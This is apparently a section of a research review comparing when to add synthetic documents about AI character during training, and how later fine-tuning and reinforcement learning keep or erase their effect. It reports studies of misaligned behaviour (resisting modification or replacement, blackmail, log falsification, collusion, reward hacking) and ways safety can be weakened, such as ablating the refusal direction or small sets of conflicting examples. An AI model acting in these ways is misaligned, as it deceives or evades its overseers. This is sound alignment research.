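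Minder and colleagues had two AI reviewers check the original risk labels for these dilemmas, and only 42.8% were clearly correct. The researchers used only the dilemmas with correct labels, but the models ranked in the same order when the others were included.

Early insertion reduced deception, power-seeking and other risks, but the model with ordinary pretraining did best on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human attempts to modify it. A developer might care most about this category. Strong values could conceivably make a model less willing to let people change them, but the paper does not establish why the result reversed, and some categories contain few questions.

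All three versions with reflections, however, resisted jailbreaks better than the two without, and the two trained on reflections at the end of pretraining did better than the one trained on them only throughout. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals learned in chat training. A developer who mainly wants Tilda to refuse harmful requests could therefore wait until the end of pretraining to add reflections. Adding them at both points produced good values and good resistance to jailbreaks, but required training on twice as many reflection tokens.

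The advantage of early insertion on dilemmas grew from 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one. This suggests that experiments on small models can miss a benefit that larger models would show. But the larger model also had a different architecture and trained on five times as much text, so the cause of the growth is unclear. Two scales, with one training run for each version, are also too few to extrapolate to commercial models.

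### Documents throughout training or near its end

Tice and colleagues inserted complete documents instead of reflections. They first tested whether text about AIs affects a model's behaviour at all by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only this text.

One model trained on unfiltered web data. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, as well as unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent machines and beings. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. The other two trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One got the scenario documents about well-behaved AIs, and the other got a matching set about badly behaved ones.

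The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Questions used to write the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the filtered data knows little about the dilemmas, whereas the added documents often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it. The documents about misaligned AIs had a much smaller effect, and it didn't extend to the held-out questions.

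All four models then went through the same chat training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. When given a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

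To study timing, Tice and colleagues took the pretrained checkpoint of the unfiltered model and added the synthetic documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. In another version, they waited until midtraining was over, then trained on a further billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half replay data. This stage made up the final 1% of training.

In the base models, late documents changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout training. After chat training the order was less clear. The model with documents about aligned AIs throughout chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of cases, and the model that read them only in the final 1% did so in 15.2%. (The 13.2% is higher than the 9% above, presumably because the prompts were different.)

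Late insertion achieved nearly the same result as insertion throughout training with an eleventh of the synthetic text, about 500 million tokens compared with about 5.5 billion. The experiment does not show that late text is more effective token for token, because 500 million tokens spread throughout training might also have been enough. Synthetic text was also far more concentrated in the final 1% of training, where it made up half of the tokens.

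The effect of the documents about misaligned AIs also depended on timing. A model trained on them throughout training ended up better behaved after chat training than the unfiltered model, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to train away. Exposure only near the end could cause misalignment that persisted through chat training. Developers who insert documents late should therefore be especially careful to remove any in which the assistant behaves badly.

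The unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven tests of general ability. This fell to 45% with documents about aligned AIs throughout training, and to 47% with either form of late insertion. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so the difference between 45% and 47% may be noise. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop in ability in their larger models with late reflections, but they say this may also be random.

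### Where the studies agree and differ

In both studies, inserting the synthetic text late in training helped, but models trained on it throughout made the best choices after chat training. The size of the gap differed. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, inserting the text only in the final 1% of training worked almost as well as including it throughout. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, late reflections did not improve performance on moral dilemmas and improved it only slightly on the constitution test.

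The amount of synthetic text cannot explain this difference, because Tice and colleagues gave their late models much less of it than their early one, while Minder and colleagues matched the amounts. A likelier explanation is that Tice and colleagues' questions closely resembled their documents. Brief late training may be enough to teach a model how AIs behave in familiar dilemmas, while unfamiliar ones require values that the model learned earlier. But this can only be part of the explanation, because Minder and colleagues' late reflections also helped little on questions about the constitution they cite.

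The type of text may matter as well. A scenario document describes an AI's decision and the reasons for it in hundreds of tokens, whereas a reflection is a brief comment on somebody else's web page. A model may need training on such comments in many contexts before they affect its own choices.

The two kinds of text also affected base models differently. Tice and colleagues' documents had a large effect before any chat training. Minder and colleagues' early reflections reduced misaligned choices by only 2.8 points at the end of pretraining, compared with 18.2 points after fine-tuning on conversations in the same persona. To find out which differences matter, researchers could insert equal amounts of Tice and colleagues' documents early and late in training, then test the models on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas.

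In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) suggest that the best time to introduce synthetic safety data may be partway through pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. The synthetic data included rewritten versions of harmful web pages that explained the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refused harmful requests. They introduced this data at the start for some models and after 20% or 60% of training for others, which saw only safe text until then. They trained another model only on safe text.

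With ordinary sampling, the safest models first saw the synthetic text after 20% or 60% of training. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. With a search procedure that discards possible replies when the model predicts a tag for harmful text, starting at the beginning of training worked best. Those models had all of training to learn what the tag meant.

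Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that earlier safety interventions make models more robust, but its results are more mixed. Sam and colleagues did not match the amount of synthetic text either, so models that started earlier also read more of it. But more text did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own. Even the models that started latest had 240 billion tokens of training left, so the study provides little evidence about insertion at the very end.

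All these models are small by commercial standards, and most of the comparisons use one training run per condition. Tice et al. and Minder et al. both measured values with multiple-choice questions, so neither study can show whether timing affects how a model acts as an agent with access to a company's email.

The different meanings of "midtraining" add to the confusion. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses the term for a stage before SFT or RL in which the model trains on safety and utility examples rather than character documents. The examples are built from prompts and follow a shared pattern of reasoning. The weak effect of late reflections on values therefore can't be generalised to every kind of midtraining. Li and colleagues, for example, got good honeypot results with a separate stage, though they did not compare this with inserting the documents earlier.

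### Starting from a finished chat model

The latest point to train on the documents is after the model has become an assistant. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts this way, which shows that a chat model can still absorb new information from documents. But making a model believe a fact about ovens is a much narrower goal than changing its character.

Google DeepMind's team had more trouble with Gemini 3 Flash. The team first midtrained a checkpoint that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and training on the documents often severely damaged the model's abilities. The team suspects this training removed basic chat skills the model had learned during fine-tuning. It thinks starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped because the model then learned those skills after training on the documents.

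The damage also made the team's evaluations hard to interpret. Suppose a developer tests Tilda by asking it to falsify a café's accounts, and the accounts remain unchanged. Tilda may have refused because the request was dishonest, or it may have forgotten how to use the spreadsheet. It might also invent an excuse for not using the spreadsheet, which could look like a principled refusal. The developer can distinguish these cases by also giving Tilda an honest task that requires the same tool.

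The team did not run an ablation on the choice of checkpoint, so its advice is an impression from practice. A direct test would train a pretrained checkpoint and a chat checkpoint on the same documents, give the pretrained one its usual chat training afterwards, and then compare the two models' traits and tool use.

A developer that starts from a pretrained checkpoint has to repeat chat training each time it revises the documents, and that training may weaken what the model learned from them. Many outside researchers cannot repeat the chat training, because companies often publish a finished chat model without the data and methods they used to make it.

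### Grafting the documents onto a chat model

Baines and colleagues used a technique called grafting to avoid this problem. They trained a base model on documents, calculated how much each of its weights had changed, and added the changes to the published chat version of the same model:

θ_graft = θ_chat + (θ_base after documents − θ_base)

If training on the documents raises one of the base model's weights from 0.20 to 0.23, and the same weight is 0.50 in the chat model, it becomes 0.53 in the grafted model. The chat model never trains on the documents directly. The method relies on the change having much the same effect in both models, which is plausible because the chat model was developed from the base model.

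Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason reliably for one of their shipping experiments, but their own short chat training did not include reasoning. They therefore trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 190 million tokens about the charter and added the resulting weight changes to Google's chat model. For the control, they did the same with 50 million tokens of unrelated text.

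Both grafted models then went through supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model with the charter graft followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than its control. The researchers call this effect weaker than in their other models, although Gemma 27B gained a similar 32 points from the same volume of documents in the usual order. The advantage was much smaller when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

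Grafting can therefore transfer at least some of what a model learns from documents. The grafted model's written reasoning sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it had seen only in the documents. But the experiment did not compare grafting with other ways of adding the documents to the same model, and the two grafts came from different amounts of training. It also did not test whether grafting avoids the loss of chat skills that Google DeepMind's team reported.

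Grafting would let Tilda's developer revise the documents and update the assistant without repeating chat training. The developer would need the base and chat versions of the same model, and would have to check that Tilda could still open a spreadsheet.

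## How later training keeps or erases the effect

Post-training can strengthen, redirect or erase what a document corpus taught, so a developer can judge the corpus only together with the training that follows. In the simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

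The copy whose documents favoured affordable goods chose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy whose documents favoured American culture took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. But copies that went straight from the documents to general instruction training, without the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

A weak result straight after training on the documents doesn't prove that a corpus about Tilda has failed, because later training on chats about business plans may still bring out what the model learned. But it may not, since Baines and colleagues found that what models learn from documents does not always generalise as expected.

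### Honeypots and the amount of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues then tried the method on the email-agent honeypots. They fine-tuned the model on single-turn conversations in which the assistant followed the spec. The honeypots were harder because the model had to use tools and accept its own replacement to behave well. The figures are averages over four training runs.

| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen2.5 32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen3 32B |
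|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also did better than fine-tuning with written reasoning but no documents. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to look for bad intentions. Training directly on the reasoning might make it less reliable evidence of those intentions, and the documents reduce the need for such training.

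The researchers also kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a comparable result. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and a tenth as many with it.

At the largest sizes, however, Qwen3 misbehaved in almost no runs, with or without the documents, if the examples included written reasoning. Enough reasoned examples may make the documents unnecessary, or the honeypots may have become too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed. They ran this scaling experiment with only one seed.

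### Persona binding

The form of the later chats matters as well as their number. Minder and colleagues wanted post-training to attach the assistant to the persona in their pretraining reflections, so they had the same generator write replies to 300,000 prompts. Each reply answered the user and included a first-person reflection in the persona's voice. For comparison, they paired the same prompts with the original replies from the public datasets.

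They calculated how much the matching replies helped a model with early reflections, then subtracted how much the same replies helped a model with ordinary pretraining:

binding gain = [S(early, matched) − S(early, original)] − [S(ordinary, matched) − S(ordinary, original)]

Here S is the score on a test. For example, if matching replies raised the first model's score by 15 points and the second's by 3, the binding gain would be 12. The subtraction removes whatever the replies teach by themselves and leaves what they bring out from pretraining.

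The binding gain was clearly positive on the moral dilemmas, where the values from the reflections did not show up with the original replies. The gain was much smaller on the constitution test and on jailbreaks. Giving the chat format the same speaker marker as the reflections made little difference, so it was the content and manner of the replies that mattered.

A developer could easily make this mistake with Tilda. The documents might describe an assistant that considers the baker's savings before answering, while the chat data, bought from another company, contains brisk lists of business tips. The finished assistant could then behave like the author of the lists, despite being trained on many documents about Tilda.

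A second experiment tested whether the assistant could learn a value that was missing from the chats. The researchers removed every chat that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained on the rest, and gave the models prompts that would normally call for that article. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after the full chat training. The model with ordinary pretraining never did, because it had never encountered the article. Some of the effect therefore came from pretraining, but about four fifths depended on the chats, and citing an article is easier than acting on it.

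Adding a label to the chats may not be enough to bind a persona. Baines and colleagues wrapped their fine-tuning answers in phrases that identified the assistant as a dispatch clerk, some of which mentioned the charter. These phrases had no strong effect on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Apart from the phrases, the fine-tuning answers were bare crew assignments, whereas Minder and colleagues had rewritten every reply in full.

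Refusals depend on the speaker marker more than values do. Minder and colleagues changed the marker at test time and, separately, removed the direction associated with refusing from the model's activations. Either change eliminated most of the resistance to jailbreaks, and the models trained on reflections lost the most. Changing the marker hardly affected their values. Removing the refusal direction weakened the values, but the models with early reflections kept their lead.

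The researchers also varied the share of safety examples in the chats from 0% to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first few per cent and only modestly above 5%. Scores on the constitution test and the dilemmas barely changed, which suggests that the models' lead on those tests came from the reflections, not the safety chats.

### Training on unrelated subjects

A company might later fine-tune Tilda on something unrelated to frankness. To simulate this, Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. Every model's values weakened, though those of the models with early reflections remained stronger than the others'. On one test of direct harmful requests, the share of requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

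When the researchers mixed in only 3,000 safety examples from the original chat training, one for every twenty chemistry examples, the success rate returned to about 2% and the models recovered most of their values. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune Tilda could give them a small sample of its original chats to mix in.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a similar loss from ordinary instruction data. In one experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion that the documents had taught, while reinforcement learning with a reward for general helpfulness did not. The fine-tuning result conflicts with the work of Tice and colleagues, whose documents kept much of their effect through chat training.

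The animal welfare researchers suggest that the results conflict because of the order of training. They trained on documents after instruction tuning, while Tice and colleagues did so before. But the experiment that compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning started from a base model, so order cannot be the whole explanation. Tice and colleagues also used far more synthetic text, and tested their models on choices between two actions instead of written answers.

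### Anthropic's reinforcement learning test

Commercial developers follow supervised fine-tuning with long runs of reinforcement learning, and the studies disagree most about this stage. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class:

1. The baseline had only generic chat and agent training, mostly on harmless tasks such as maths and coding.
2. Another version trained on documents about the constitution before the same generic data.
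3. A third trained on the documents and then on high-quality chats about avoiding harm.
4. The last trained on the documents and then on chats in which the assistant answered questions about its values.

All four then went through reinforcement learning on environments that reward harmless behaviour. The researchers tested them during the run with honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated audit. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality chats persisted, and reinforcement learning added to them. The researchers conclude that these methods together produce a better final model.

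Comparing the baseline with the second version is the most informative, because they differ only in the documents. The comparison shows that safety training did not make the documents redundant. But this reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The researchers chose these environments because they were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Later training that rewarded something else, such as high ratings from users who enjoy praise, would be a harder test of whether Tilda stays frank.

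Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in environments that encourage it. Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model trained with these methods, never misbehaved in Anthropic's agentic honeypots, so the combination evidently works alongside a full commercial training process. But Anthropic changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, and there is no matching model trained without the documents for comparison.

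### OpenAI's reinforcement learning test

OpenAI tested the scenario documents from Tice and colleagues with a less favourable kind of later training. It trained one copy of its model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. Each set contained about 340 million tokens, with no ordinary text mixed in.

All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have amplified or hidden the documents' effect. The copies ended up equally capable, but the documents had less influence on tests that resembled them less.

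| Test | Good-AI documents against bad-AI documents | Either kind against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used to write the documents | Good-AI documents clearly better | Good-AI better, bad-AI worse |
| Similar questions from a safety textbook | Same order, smaller difference | Same order, smaller difference |
| Seven chat tests | Mostly about the same | Both as good or better |
| Agent tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

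The first two copies differed on two chat tests. The copy trained on good AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on bad AIs did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs that call for sustained concern about people's well-being. In the agent tests, the copy trained on good AIs had the best scores for not colluding with another agent and not falsifying logs, but the worst for checking long documents honestly.

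Reinforcement learning affected scores on these less familiar tests more than the documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during the run, even though the run included no safety training.

OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation for why documents about misaligned AIs sometimes helped, but they suggest two ideas that they did not test. Such documents may make alignment failures more prominent to the model, which could then learn good conduct from reinforcement learning more quickly. Or the documents may merely make the model better at recognising tests.

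Anthropic's persistence test had no control like the copy trained on documents about bad AIs, so some of Anthropic's gains could have come from training on text about AI conduct in general.

A difference remained on the dilemmas closest to the documents after all the later training, although OpenAI's summary says that the harm from the bad-AI documents tended to disappear. The results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning simply erased the documents' effect. The documents may never have taught much that applied outside such dilemmas.

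### When 2% of the examples disagree

In both of those studies, the later training either agreed with the documents or left open what the assistant should value. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a small part of the later training contradicts the documents. They used the shipping task with 8,192 ambiguous examples, in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on these examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of cases where the charter conflicted with price.

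The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with assignments in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter favoured. The rate at which the model followed the charter fell to 13%, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In the opposite experiment, a model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92% of cases, but in only 46% after 2% of the examples were changed to favour the charter.

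A simple calculation helps explain how so few examples can matter so much. Suppose the documents leave the model with odds of r to 1 that the clerk follows the charter. Each of the 8,028 ambiguous examples is equally likely under both motives, so none of them changes the odds. If each conflicting example is k times as likely under the profit motive, the odds become

odds of charter to profit = r / k¹⁶⁴

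Even if k is only 1.1, the 164 examples multiply the odds in favour of profit by about 6 million. Language models do not update this neatly, but the profit motive fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 98% of them. The model may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from its data instead of forgetting the charter.

In Tilda's chat data, 2% of replies could easily praise hopeless plans, perhaps because raters liked the tone. If most of the other chats are about recipes and spreadsheets, these flattering replies may be the only direct evidence of how Tilda handles bad news.

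The researchers also tried a mixture with no consistent motive, in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. The documents could therefore have determined which motive the model followed, but training on the mixture removed most of their benefit. This is better evidence that the documents' effect is fragile, though a model that copies its examples would also split its choices evenly when the motives conflict.

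Adding more documents did little to protect the charter. In Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and in GLM-4.5-Air, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected choices more than large changes in the amount of document text did. Only the GLM model trained on 190 million tokens about profit clearly resisted the conflicting examples. Most conditions had a single training run.

After fine-tuning with conflicting examples, the model's choices also began to depend on price. The charter's choice cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew on average, and the researchers varied this ratio. With ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter-trained model followed the charter at a steady rate regardless of the price difference. With 2% conflicting examples, it followed the charter much less as the price difference grew. Some preference for the charter may have survived when the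 difference was small, but a model that chose only by price would also sometimes pick the charter's crew when the prices were nearly equal.

Baines and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues that found a similar limit. Training on constitutional documents helped in several settings, but after supervised fine-tuning its effects were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure or conflict.

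### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments

Baines and colleagues also trained their grafted Gemma models with reinforcement learning instead of example assignments. The assignments were still ambiguous, so the reward never favoured one motive over the other. The charter-trained model's advantage over its control fell from 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning to 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both models then usually chose the cheapest crew.

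When it wrote out its reasoning, the charter-trained model had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after 256 training steps. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews but then chose the cheapest crew anyway, and it still professed the charter when asked. The researchers cannot tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

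One possible reason is that the reward was less neutral than it looks. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while the charter requires a series of checks. A model that applies the charter without writing out its reasoning will make more mistakes and earn less reward, so training may favour the easier rule. Nobody has tested this, but it would apply to Tilda too. If both flattery and careful criticism can earn a good rating, training may favour whichever the model can produce more reliably.

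These results are weaker evidence than the supervised experiments, because the charter model and its control had trained on different amounts of text.

### Documents that explain bad examples

Documents can also prepare a model for training data that the developer knows is bad. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) adapted inoculation prompting, a technique in which a system prompt tells the model during training that it is a harmful assistant. The prompt gives the model a local explanation for the harmful replies it is learning. When the developer removes the prompt after training, the model misbehaves less than if it had been trained without it.

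O'Brien and colleagues moved the explanation into documents. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary to name a quarantine mode, then wrote documents in which AIs behave badly in that mode for research purposes and behave well outside it. Because the token was new, it had no earlier meaning that could conflict with the documents. The developer can also prevent the finished model from producing it.

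The researchers trained the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, on 300 million tokens each of these documents and replay data. After ordinary chat training, they trained it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The system prompts placed the assistant in quarantine mode. Some versions of the data also had a harmless feature that the researchers wanted the model to keep, such as replies in German or in Shakespearean English.

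Without the special token in the prompt, the model gave bad advice in 21% of new cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles carried over to ordinary conversation, so the model retained some of what it learned in quarantine mode.

The content of the documents explains only part of the reduction in misalignment. Documents in which the AI turned every quarantined conversation to baking, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, also reduced misalignment, though by less. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses no documents, did better on the advice questions and about as well on the broader tests.

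Quarantine-mode behavior also appeared without the special token when the researchers prompted the model with ordinary words that resembled the training prompts.

| System prompt at test time | Bad advice | Misalignment on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

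Before the harmful fine-tuning, all four prompts had produced almost no misalignment. The documents and later training had therefore together created a problem that testing the model after training on the documents alone would have missed.

The results also depended on the number of documents and the size of the model. Ten million tokens of documents had little effect, and 300 million worked best. At 1.8 billion, the method worked less well, and bad advice rose from 26% to 38%. The researchers suspect that with too many documents the model learns the bad conduct better than the condition attached to it, much as models can miss the word "never". The same method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one.

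Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results. When the researchers rewarded harmful advice directly, the model trained on a mixture of documents covering all three kinds of bad conduct stayed well behaved outside quarantine mode in every run. Inoculation prompting and each narrower set of documents failed in at least one run. But when the researchers also rewarded following formatting instructions, the midtrained models partly associated misbehaviour with those instructions and behaved worse when a test prompt included them. Inoculation prompting largely avoided this problem.

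The 18,447 harmful conversations did less damage here than 164 profit-seeking assignments did in the shipping experiment. The quarantine documents described the bad examples in advance, and a prompt marked each conversation as belonging to the exception, while the 164 assignments had no marker. A developer could mark only data they already suspected, and would probably not know which 2% of Tilda's chats contained flattery.

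### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments differ in at least six ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

| Difference | Kutasov and colleagues: gains persisted | OpenAI: gains faded | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Claude's constitution and character | AIs in high-stakes dilemmas | No comparison with the same later training |
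| Genre | Varied imitations of pretraining text | Short articles, lectures and fiction, each about one decision | No comparison with the same later training |
| Replay | Not stated | None | No comparison of persistence with and without it |
| Safety training | Some in the chats, then harmlessness environments | None | Share of safety chats varied, but only before any reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for harmless behaviour | Rewards for correct answers in maths, coding and reasoning | Compared with supervised fine-tuning, but not one kind with the other |
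| Evaluation | Honeypots, constitution questions and an audit | Multiple-choice, chat and agent tests | Near and distant tests run on the same models |

Differences in evaluation are the best-supported explanation for the two studies' different results, because OpenAI gave the same three models tests that resembled the documents to different degrees. The studies also partly agree where their tests overlap, since documents about well-behaved AIs helped in both studies' blackmail scenarios. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from averaging over different tests.

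Replay alone probably doesn't determine whether the effect survives later training. Baines and colleagues mixed in as much ordinary text as synthetic text, and 164 examples still reversed their model's choices. The absence of safety chats doesn't fully explain the outcome either, since Minder and colleagues' early reflections kept their advantage even when the chats contained no safety examples. But those chats were in the persona's own voice, and the researchers say it is still an open question whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning.

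The type of reinforcement learning could plausibly explain the difference, but this has not been tested. The content of the documents could also explain it, because a constitution gives reasons that apply to many situations, while a dilemma about a data centre may teach a model only about similar dilemmas. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on each corpus, then put some copies from each group through reinforcement learning on maths and coding and the others through harmlessness training. If the constitution documents lost their effect after maths and coding but the scenario documents kept theirs after harmlessness training, the type of later training would be the likelier cause.
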